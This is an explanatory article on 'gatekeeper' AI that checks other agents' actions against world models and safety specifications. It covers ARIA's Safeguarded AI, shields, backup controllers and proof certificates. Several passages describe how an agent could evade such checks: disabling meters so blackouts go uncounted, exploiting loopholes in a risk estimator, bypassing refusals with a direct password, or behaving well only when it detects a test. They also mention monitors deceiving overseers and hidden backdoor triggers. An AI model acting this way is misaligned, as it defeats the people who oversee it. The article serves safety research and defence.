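# Gatekeeper AI: using one AI system, grounded in a scientific world model, to check and constrain others

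## What a gatekeeper AI is and where it can fail

A gatekeeper AI decides whether another AI system may take a proposed action, or whether the whole system may be deployed. It gives permission only if the predicted risk of harm is low enough. The idea comes from a strand of AI safety research that does not rely on powerful AI systems to behave well of their own accord. The best-developed proposals date from 2024 and 2025. Some come from a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, and others from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, whose gatekeeper would make predictions but have no goals. Both groups want the gatekeeper to predict consequences using an explicit model of the world, so that people can check its decisions.

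The systems that call for such a check are mostly agents. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an AI agent as a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision and can use tools, browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents. The guarded agent is the one whose actions a gatekeeper checks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the document that set out ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) asked for a gatekeeper able to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of such an agent. Full understanding is a demanding standard, but Dalrymple accepts a model of only those aspects of the world that matter for the task.

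### The parts of a gatekeeper

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues. It divides the work among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

A world model describes how the relevant part of the world behaves, precisely enough to compute with. Given the present state of the world and an action, it returns probabilities for what comes next. It can also return a set of probability distributions for cases where nobody can justify a single probability, such as what a particular person will do. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the agent, or one of its actions, meets the specification.

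Let π be the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has seen and done so far, and let m be the world model. The specification assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the agent causes a blackout within a day. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the agent passes if the result falls in a permitted range. The strongest kind of verifier supplies a mathematical proof that the number is in that range.

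A gatekeeper needs a world model to check whether an agent's outputs would cause harm in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only check how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs. It could confirm that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that a command to open a circuit breaker is safe, because an identical command could be safe on a quiet night and dangerous during a storm.

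Many checkers now in use have no separate world model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a large language model as a monitor. It reads the agent's actions or written reasoning, and the developer can block what it flags. Whatever the monitor has learned about breakers and storms is stored in its numerical weights, and its verdicts are based on that learning. The verdicts may be good, but when one is wrong, an engineer has no stated assumption to find and correct.

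A gatekeeper's world model can be learned, as long as someone other than its maker can inspect it and calculate with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models on a scale from no model, through a trained black-box simulator, to causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly from a machine's draft. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version of it for a verifier to use.

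### Why testing was thought insufficient

Developers already test AI systems before release, and a gatekeeper is an expensive addition. The case for it rests on what a test can establish. In an evaluation, as Dalrymple describes it, the evaluator takes a finite set Q of questions, samples the system's answers and counts the unsafe ones. The developer releases the system if

share of unsafe answers, among sampled answers to the questions in Q, ≤ p%.

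The guarantee he wanted instead covers an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions in the place where the system will run:

for every condition C in I, the probability that the system, starting from C, ends up doing something unsafe ≤ p%.

The test yields an average over the cases that somebody thought to write down. A system with a low average can still fail every time on an input outside Q, and an attacker needs only one such input. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, which creates many more conditions that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. An insider could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it.

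More testing provides only limited assurance. The same authors consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This slightly overstates what the record shows. A car that fails once per million miles on average would complete such a run about 37% of the time, so at 95% confidence the record supports only an upper bound of about three failures per million miles. Even that bound applies only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may, for example, drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them.

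In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls tests "spot checks" and raises a worry specific to AI, that a system could recognise it is being tested and behave well during the test. He still thinks the law should require tests, but says a system that passes them may be dangerous anyway.

The guarantee also has a weakness, which its advocates acknowledge. It depends on someone's decision about what belongs in I and on the world model that produces the probability on the left-hand side. A proof covers every case, unlike a test, which runs the real system on only a few. But the proof applies to a description of the world, so it is only as reliable as that description.

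A less ambitious way to use a world model is to check an agent's actions as they come up. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this because an AI can't be tested in every context. The paper uses the term "guardrail" for this kind of run-time gatekeeper, which rejects an action if the probability of harm in that context is too high. A guardrail only has to assess one situation at a time, whereas approval before deployment has to cover all of them, but it must answer while the agent waits.

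Dalrymple wanted both advance checks and run-time checks to be available. Checking every case in advance can take exponentially growing amounts of computation, in which case run-time checks are the practical choice. They are also useful after a system has passed the advance check, since they can reveal that its real surroundings no longer match the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's goal-free design, likewise describes a gatekeeper that examines an agent during training and then filters every action once the agent is in use.

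### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent runs part of a regional electricity grid and proposes to switch off a power line so a crew can repair it. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists grid balancing as one of the jobs a gatekeeper might supervise.

The gatekeeper feeds the current state of the grid and the proposed action into its world model. With the line off, its load moves to a neighbouring line. The model gives a 6% chance that the neighbour overloads and trips, and a 50% chance that such a trip spreads into a blackout. If the neighbour holds, nothing happens. The chance of a blackout is therefore 0.06 × 0.5, or 3%. This is a small case of a formula that Bengio and colleagues give for the probability of harm:

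P(harm | state, action) = sum, over possible next states, of P(next state | state, action) × P(harm | next state).

The gatekeeper then repeats the calculation with the line left on and gets a 0.1% chance of a blackout. Under the specification, an action may add at most one percentage point to that chance. Switching off the line would add 2.9 points, so the gatekeeper blocks the action.

The comparison with doing nothing matters because a flat limit on risk could forbid an action that makes everyone safer. In a storm, for example, the chance of a blackout might be 5% if the agent does nothing and 2% if it switches the line off. A flat limit of 1% would forbid switching it off. Dalrymple builds the comparison into his model specification, which limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed "if the AI did nothing". Strictly, that is the probability of a blackout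 that inaction would have avoided. In the first example it is between 2.9% and 3%, depending on how far the two risks overlap, so the gatekeeper refuses either way.

Even if each action stays within its risk limit, the total risk can become large. If the agent takes a hundred actions, each adding just under one percentage point of independent blackout risk, the chance of at least one blackout is about 63%. A run-time specification therefore has to either limit each action to much less than the overall risk people will accept, or keep a running total of the risk.

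### Four points of failure

The refusal protects the grid only if the world model, the safety specification, the check and the enforcement of the verdict are all sound. A fault in any of them is enough to black out the region, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

A gatekeeper can fail because its world model is wrong. In a heatwave, for example, the neighbouring line can carry less than usual, but the model still uses the old figure. It puts the risk at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, and the gatekeeper, calculating correctly from the model, approves the action. Models learned from data are especially prone to confident errors in situations unlike those they learned from. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple measure of how much model error weakens a safety guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for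 n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 61% after 500 steps.

An accurate model doesn't help if the specification measures the wrong thing. The specification here counts only blackouts, so it would permit an action that leaves a hospital connected but with too little voltage. Because harm is hard to define, people who write specifications tend to use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. A capable agent searching hard for permitted plans is likely to find cases where harm occurs without the proxy. Bengio and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which the agent steers towards states where harm has occurred but the record shows none. For example, if the specification defines a blackout by meter readings, an agent could disable the meters so that the blackouts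 it causes aren't counted. The specification also sets the permitted excess of one percentage point, and no calculation can settle whether the people who depend on the grid would accept it.

The check can be wrong even when the model and the specification are right. An exact calculation for a real grid may take too long, so the verifier may rely on a neural network's estimate, which might put the risk at 0.8% when the model implies 3%. Such errors may not be random. Bengio asks how anyone could be sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If it had, it would propose the actions whose risk the estimator understates.

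Where proofs are available, they offer a way around this. A proof certificate is a record that lets a small, trusted program confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it, so a capable but untrusted AI can do the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a program at a few hundred lines. This approach solves many of the problems with the check, but none of those with the model or the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 rewrite of ARIA's thesis, Ammann therefore expects that as proofs become more common, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to audit those carefully.

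The last place a gatekeeper can fail is enforcement. It may correctly refuse to let an agent switch off the line, but the agent can do so anyway if it has a password that lets it command the switch directly. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Approval before deployment can fail in a similar but less noticeable way if the operator installs an updated controller and the certificate on file is for the old one. Ammann lists this among the open problems, since anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to think it applies to the system actually running.

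The system must also remain safe after the gatekeeper refuses an action. Leaving a power line on is easy, but disabling the controller of a moving car is dangerous. Designs for settings like the second include a backup controller, a simpler one already shown to be safe, which takes over when a check fails.

### Why the checker needs trust of its own

A gatekeeper that understands less than the agent it checks will miss things. Bengio has said that a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that powerful agents will eventually overrun today's weak monitors, but that a state-of-the-art agent used as the monitor, which he compared to a prison guard who cannot be trusted with the keys, might deceive the people relying on it.

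AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another, and that they cannot yet guarantee such systems will always behave as intended. If the monitor had the same kind of training as the agent, most reasons for doubting the agent also apply to the monitor.

Bengio argues that predicting harm takes knowledge of the world but no goals, so a very capable predictor need not be an agent. ARIA originally proposed to leave the capable AI untrusted and rely on a small program that checks its proofs. But that program cannot check whether the world model and the specification are right, and in ARIA's plan frontier AI helps write both. Dalrymple therefore required teams of humans to audit the models before anyone treats them as the truth about the grid.

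## Before 2024: shields, backup controllers, checkable proofs and contained oracles

ARIA's plan to trust something smaller instead of the capable AI itself had precedents in several fields. Machine learning researchers had built filters that block a learning agent's unsafe actions. Control engineers knew how to let an unproven controller fly an aircraft while keeping a safe manoeuvre in reserve, and computer scientists knew how to check a proof from someone they didn't trust. All three methods needed a correct description of the system they were protecting. AI safety researchers had also considered confining a powerful AI to answering questions.

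### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, which is dangerous when some actions cause crashes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a filter called a shield between the agent and its environment. They compute the shield before learning starts, from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment.

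The computation treats safety as a game. On each turn the environment makes any move the model allows, and then the agent acts. The environment wins if it forces a violation of the specification. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, however the environment moves. The shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of those states. It therefore intervenes well before any harm occurs, as a car heading for a cliff has to brake before it reaches the edge.

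One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between one and two litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to six litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lose up to three litres before the agent can reopen it, so when the tank is low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres. Between those levels, the agent can learn which filling pattern uses the least energy.

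A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Replacement works even on a fully trained agent that has no information about the shield. But an agent whose unsafe choices are replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated driving task, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. In the driving task, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still hitting walls at the end of the run. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation, such as running out of oxygen under water, without changing the agent's performance. These were small problems whose rules the researchers could write down. The shields for the grid worlds, the driving task and the tank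 each took two seconds or less to compute.

The same paper calls the need for a model the main downside of its approach. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won. Suppose a leak drains the tank faster than one litre per second. Once the readings contradict the model, the shield permits every action, including the ones that empty the tank.

Many environments offer no action that is certain to be safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each action a they compute val(a), the lowest crash probability that the agent can still attain after taking a, provided it makes the safest choices from then on. A shield with strictness δ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps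 the action if

δ × val(a) ≤ the lowest val of any action available in that state.

Suppose action A has a value of 0.03 and action B a value of 0.15. The shield never removes A, because δ × 0.03 cannot exceed 0.03. It keeps B if δ × 0.15 ≤ 0.03, which means δ ≤ 0.2, and removes it otherwise.

The formal definition of δ uses a ratio, so δ = 0.5 permits any action with up to twice the lowest available risk. The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which sounds like a difference between two probabilities. Using a ratio can give odd results. If the safest action has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the shield blocks an action with a three-in-a-million chance, but it allows an action with a 75% chance if the safest one has a 40% chance. A limit of one percentage point of added risk, like the one in the electricity grid example, would reverse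 both decisions.

A relative rule never removes the safest action, so the agent always has something to do. But the rule doesn't limit the total risk, because val(a) is calculated as if the agent will act safely afterwards, which the shield doesn't require. Suppose that at each step a careful move has a 1% chance of a crash and a quick move 2%, and that the shield calculates risk over the next ten steps. Ten careful moves give a crash probability of 9.6%. One quick move followed by nine careful ones gives 10.5%, which even a strict shield with δ = 0.9 allows. The shield allows the quick move again at the next step, and an agent that makes it ten times in a row has an 18.3% chance of crashing.

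Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the shield can allow a series of bad choices. They describe a more conservative version that assumes the worst choices will follow each action and puts a fixed limit on the resulting risk. This caps the total risk, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

Their main experiment used the arcade game Pac-Man. They learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, and they had the shield look only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in a learned model accumulate over longer periods. Across 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though the shield raised its score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Computing the shield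 for that maze took nearly six hours on one processor.

Researchers are still working on both weaknesses. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields with probabilistic guarantees. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields that learn the model they need.

### Backup controllers

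Vehicles have inertia, so a check that the next state is safe may come too late to prevent a collision. The simplex architecture addresses this with a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system most of the time, and a decision module switches to the backup if leaving the advanced controller in charge could soon cause a violation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier.

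Proving the backup safe is manageable when the system obeys linear equations, but there is no direct method for most others. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for that proof by checking more while the system runs. Their version goes through four steps each time it acts:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
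2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends with one the system can repeat forever. A car's plan might end with it parked at the roadside.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to check that the plan stays safe at every future step, whatever disturbances the model allows. If it does, the new plan replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, or if the check runs out of time, the stored plan remains.
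4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

The safety proof is by induction and assumes that the system starts with a safe plan. If the stored plan is safe at one step, the system acts on a safe plan, because the decision module replaces the stored plan only with another that has passed the check. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still safe, because the check covered every disturbance in the model. The system therefore has a safe plan at the next step, and so at every later step.

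The proof requires only a safe initial plan, a correct check and an accurate model. It assumes nothing about either controller, so both could be faulty neural networks, and the advanced controller could even be trying to cause a crash. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model excessive, since conventional control theory needs one too.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it might leave an aircraft circling forever. The paper therefore includes a second theorem giving conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control: its commands must always leave a way back to safety, the backup must find that way whenever it exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

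The main test simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. For the backup, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, those networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. The black-box design, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the black-box design kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. But the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, so the experiment could not show whether that half-foot margin would hold in real flight.

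In ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple cites this design as a way to check an AI system's actions at run time, and describes a slightly looser version. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup controller would still be "very likely" to return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over, relying on the previous step's certificate. The "very likely" standard weakens the induction, because each certificate allows a small risk and these risks add up over many steps.

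The approach also needs a safe state to return to. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an AI agent that has sent money or published a document may have no equivalent.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

A decision module has to finish its check while the aircraft is flying, but a software supplier can do the hard part beforehand. In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, for example that it never treats ordinary data as a memory address. The computer that receives the program checks the proof before running it, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro later made proof-carrying code a basis of their plan for AI (Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably safe systems*, 2023).

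This works because a formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A checker tests the steps one at a time. A proof of a false claim must contain at least one invalid step, and the checker will reject that step whether a person or a superintelligent AI wrote it. Checking is also fast. The checker Tegmark and Omohundro cite, for a library of formal mathematics called Metamath, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

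Finding a proof is much harder than checking it, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A proof of 40 binary symbols is one of about a trillion possible strings, but if the problem splits into two parts with proofs of 20 symbols each, the search covers only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding such splits, as human programmers are at dividing a large program into functions.

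The proof certificates in ARIA's thesis come from work on certifying algorithms, which supply easily checked evidence with every answer. For example, an algorithm that reports that 8,051 is not prime could attach the factors 83 and 97, which anyone can multiply to check the answer. For physical systems, one kind of evidence Dalrymple lists is a barrier certificate, which is a function of the system's state. The function is negative wherever the system can start and positive wherever it is unsafe, and it never increases as the system moves, so the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. A neural network can propose the function, and the checker only has to confirm these three properties.

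Checking that the function never increases, however, requires equations for how the system moves. If those equations leave out the wind, the checker will approve a certificate even if a gust could blow the aircraft into another one. The task is easier with proof-carrying code because the proof describes a program, and the rules of the programming language determine almost everything the program can do.

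### Oracles and sandboxes

Some researchers asked whether an AI more capable than people should act in the world at all. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its owners could use the answers selfishly, and some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are dangerous in themselves. An oracle with its own aims could also pursue those aims by giving advice that people act on.

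In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for sandboxes, software that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. The strictest sandboxes run on a machine with no network connection. A sandbox doesn't need a model of the world, because it closes off channels regardless of what would happen if the AI used them. Some researchers have argued that no procedure can determine in general whether a superintelligent program is safely contained. Even a perfect sandbox would have to let answers out to be useful, and someone would still have to decide which answers were safe to act on.

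A gatekeeper can make this channel much narrower, since it needs only a probability of harm or a machine-checkable proof from an oracle. It is harder to hide a plan in a single number than in an essay. But one falsely low number can let a harmful action through, so relying on the number still requires trust in the oracle's estimate. A checkable proof removes that requirement, provided the model and the specification are right.

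### Two proposals for advanced AI

Dalrymple combined several of these ideas in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he posted as davidad. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates it to 20 December 2022 and lists Eric Drexler as another proponent of the general approach. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for "open agencies" as an alternative to opaque, unitary agents. Open agencies combine human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out tasks.

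The draft separates three jobs that a single agent would otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. MuZero, an AI system that plays board games, already plans with a learned model, and davidad cites it as evidence that the separation need not make a system less capable. But nobody designed MuZero's model for people to read. Davidad wanted a world model that people would collectively understand as well as they understand existing science. AI services would draft the model and help people state their wishes in its formal language. People would review each change, much as programmers review changes to shared code, and decide together whether to deploy the result.

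Because nobody can be sure which model is right, the draft uses a set M of models and takes the worst case. An AI policy π passes if

for every model m in M, the probability under m that π causes serious harm ≤ ε.

If three models estimate the probability at 0.1%, 0.3% and 4%, the policy has to pass using the 4% estimate. Other AI systems could help the checker finish sooner but could not change its result. Proof-carrying code relies on the same division of labour.

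A commenter on the post pointed out that M has to be broad enough to include a model in which a dangerous policy's harm is visible, but not so broad that no useful policy passes. He wanted to see this work in a small example first. He also noted that an AI capable of finding a policy that passes would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, because it might find one that met the formal statement and still did harm.

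davidad named four hypotheses on which the plan depended. The world model has to be accurate enough and still understandable. There must be a list of features of the future, readable by people, whose absence would make human survival very likely. It must become practical to train policies that a checker can verify, soon enough for developers to prefer them. And time limits on an AI's plans must be able to prevent it from locking in a particular future. He thought that if any of these failed, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the checker, because if verification is infeasible no proof will appear. It is less plausible for the world model, since people could understand every part of it and still not notice that something was missing.

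Tegmark and Omohundro concentrated more on enforcement. They proposed "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a proof or a credential before a device acts. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to make and release a virus. Under provable contracts, the design software would not produce the virus, chips would not run an uncertified AI, and DNA synthesisers would not start or drones take off without a proof of safety. A stolen password would not be enough to operate a device that also required a proof.

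They also expected that most of the AI programs allowed to run would not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. A neural network would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Dalrymple's later plan for ARIA instead aimed to train neural networks that a verifier could check.

The subtitle of their paper calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that matches people across most tasks. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

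That inference is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It is weaker for a physical machine. If the axioms describe the machine only loosely, there may be no proof simply because the description also fits some other, unsafe machine. Any proof that does exist covers only the attacks that the description includes. The theorem therefore supports preferring provable designs, but it does not show that every other approach must fail.

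In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify complex code without human help. The best system they cited had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and they expected rapid progress, which has since come. They wanted people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and suggested starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Physical devices would be harder. They listed several open problems, including how to bound the error when engineers model a lock, a motor or a DNA synthesiser as a computation. A synthesiser that required a proof of safety would also need a formal definition of which DNA sequences are dangerous, and biologists cannot yet give a complete one.

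## 2024: ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper built on world models and proofs

Dalrymple got the chance to build much of what his open agency draft had sketched when he became a programme director at ARIA, which committed £59 million over four years to his programme, Safeguarded AI. He told TNW, for its news report on the launch, *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), that AI companies' safety methods rely on finite samples, while starting from formal logic risks having to build AI capabilities from scratch. He wanted to use existing frontier models as "an engine to drive at speed, but along rails of mathematical reasoning". Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024).

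### From a frontier model to a deployed agent

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's thesis is a workflow that starts with a pretrained frontier model and ends with an agent that has a proof of safety attached. Developers make several copies of the model and train each one further for a different job.

One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people an agent would affect, and turns their wishes into proposed edits to the safety specification. Others talk with scientists, read papers or analyse measurements, and propose edits to the world model. For an electricity grid, they might take each line's capacity from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and estimate from past readings how demand varies with the weather. Dalrymple limits these copies to roughly human ability, while the copies that search for proofs and run the equipment could be far more capable. This makes sense because a program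 can check a proof, but people have to judge a world model's assumptions themselves.

All the edits go into a version control system, which programmers use to record changes to shared code, and people review every one. The reviewers need a language that they can read and a machine can calculate with. It also has to connect models from different fields, since a lockdown during an epidemic changes how much electricity a city uses. Dalrymple's programme funded 22 theory projects to define this language in a single document about as long as a dissertation. He agreed with the AI researcher Richard Sutton that the world is too complex for a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist, so he wanted users, rather than the teams, to define the kinds they needed.

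Another copy of the frontier model then searches for a proof that the agent meets the specification. Meanwhile, a training process adapts the agent to make such a proof easier to find. This training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, but developers may also prune or compress the agent's neural network. When the verifier finds a situation where the agent would break the specification, the training process can add that situation to its examples. It can also use a shield to keep the agent from trying actions that the verifier would reject.

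A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. If it rejects the certificate, it returns a counterexample or an error message and the search continues. If it accepts, then according to the world model, the agent stays within the permitted risk from every starting condition in the family I. Representatives of the people affected still decide whether to deploy the agent. As a stretch goal, Dalrymple wanted the same software to turn the verified network into the program that runs, so that nobody could mistakenly install a controller other than the one the certificate covers.

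A method for making AI obey any specification could also serve someone with a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted a single UK organisation to do the machine learning work under tight security and keep most of its ideas secret. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a planned £18 million grant for this organisation, whose board would have to act in the interest of humanity at large when deciding what to release. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme.

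### The one-in-10,000 limit on harm

As an example of a specification, Dalrymple gives a limit on the harm that an AI controller may cause. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P over ω [ some person v comes to harm in Run(AI, ω) but not in Run(Nothing, ω) ] < 0.0001.

The symbol ω (omega) stands for one possible combination of outcomes for everything the model leaves uncertain, from the weather to equipment faults. Given ω, the model computes a single history of the world. Run(AI, ω) is the history with the AI in control, and Run(Nothing, ω) is the history in which the AI does nothing. The condition in brackets is true if at least one person is harmed with the AI in control but would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. P is the total probability of the values of ω that make the condition true.

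Suppose the model has a million equally likely values of ω, and someone comes to harm under the AI in 300 of them. In 250 of those cases, exactly the same people would have come to harm anyway, perhaps because of a storm. Only the other 50 count against the AI, which is a probability of 0.5 in 10,000, so the AI passes.

The comparison is made separately for each person. If inaction would cut off power to ten patients who depend on ventilators, and the AI saves them by cutting off power to one patient elsewhere, this counts against the AI because that one patient would have been safe without it. A grid controller that often made such trades would fail, even if it saved many lives overall.

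The condition also treats harm to one person the same as harm to a million, since either makes it true. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a remedy from other industries, the societal risk curve, which sets a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A specification could include a separate limit for each size of accident.

The formula also doesn't specify a time period. If the limit applied to each day separately, the chance of harm over a year could reach about 3.6%. In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple asks for guarantees over a finite period, which someone would have to choose for each application.

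Under this formula, an AI that does nothing can never be at fault. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* instead defines harm relative to a default level of wellbeing. An event causes harm if it leaves someone below the default and some alternative would have left them better off. If the default for a household is an uninterrupted power supply, an AI that lets a preventable blackout happen has harmed the household by doing nothing. This definition suits a grid controller better, because people rely on it to act. But someone has to set the default, and people may disagree about what they are entitled to expect.

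### Unknowns without probabilities

Dalrymple wanted world models that could express two kinds of uncertainty. Weather records can support a probability for a gale tomorrow, but nobody has comparable grounds for a probability that a neighbouring grid operator will change its plans. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Where the evidence supports a probability, the model includes it. Elsewhere, the model lists what could happen, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every possibility.

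Suppose there is a 50% chance of a gale, and the neighbouring operator will either import or export power. The AI's chance of harming someone is 1.6 in 10,000 if the operator imports during a gale or exports in calm weather, and zero otherwise. If the operator has to commit a day ahead, the overall risk is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8 in 10,000, whether it imports or exports, so the AI stays under the limit of 1 in 10,000. But if the operator can wait to see the weather, in the worst case it imports in a gale and exports in a calm, and the risk is 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

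The result depends on whether the operator chooses before or after the weather is known, so a modelling language has to keep track of the order. Participants in a workshop that Dalrymple held in December 2023 noted that the available mathematics for combining the two forms of uncertainty is not commutative, meaning that swapping two apparently independent steps can change the answer. This makes programs hard to write and rearrange. The participants asked whether someone could find a commutative version.

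Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using lists of possibilities for human behaviour in particular. They argue that a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI, and that people probably could not read it. A list of what people might do is much easier to read. But the modellers have to leave some behaviour out, because no self-driving car is safe if any other driver may swerve into it at any moment. The proof will not cover the behaviour they leave out.

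### A barrier certificate for a drone

With a barrier certificate, one of the forms of proof that Dalrymple had in mind, a short argument can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a drone might be flying along a path with a wall three metres to one side. Its distance from the path towards the wall is x metres, and its speed in that direction is y metres per second. The controller steers the drone back by giving it a sideways acceleration of −x − y. The drone may start with any x and y for which x² + y² ≤ 1, and it is unsafe if x reaches 3.

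An AI proposes the function B = x² + y² − 4. The checker then confirms three facts:

- At every permitted start, B is at most 1 − 4 = −3, which is negative.
- At or beyond the wall, B is at least 9 − 4 = 5, which is positive.
- As the drone moves, B changes at the rate 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y², which is never positive, so B never increases.

Since B starts below zero and never increases, the drone can't reach the wall. Unlike a simulation, which covers one flight, this argument covers every permitted start and all future time.

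Now add wind to the model as an unknown without a probability: a sideways push w of up to 0.4 metres per second squared in either direction, which may change at any time. The rate of change of B becomes −2y² + 2yw. This is positive when, for example, y = 0.1 and w = 0.4, so the checker rejects the certificate. That doesn't mean the drone is unsafe, only that this function no longer proves it safe. The AI has to search again, and might find

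B = 1.5x² + xy + y² − 2.

This function is also negative at every permitted start and positive at the wall. Its rate of change is −x² − y² + w(x + 2y). Wind can make this rate positive near the path, but for every push of up to 0.4, the rate is negative wherever B equals zero. The drone therefore cannot reach the wall under such pushes, because B would first have to rise through zero. This function was harder to find than the first, but almost as easy to check.

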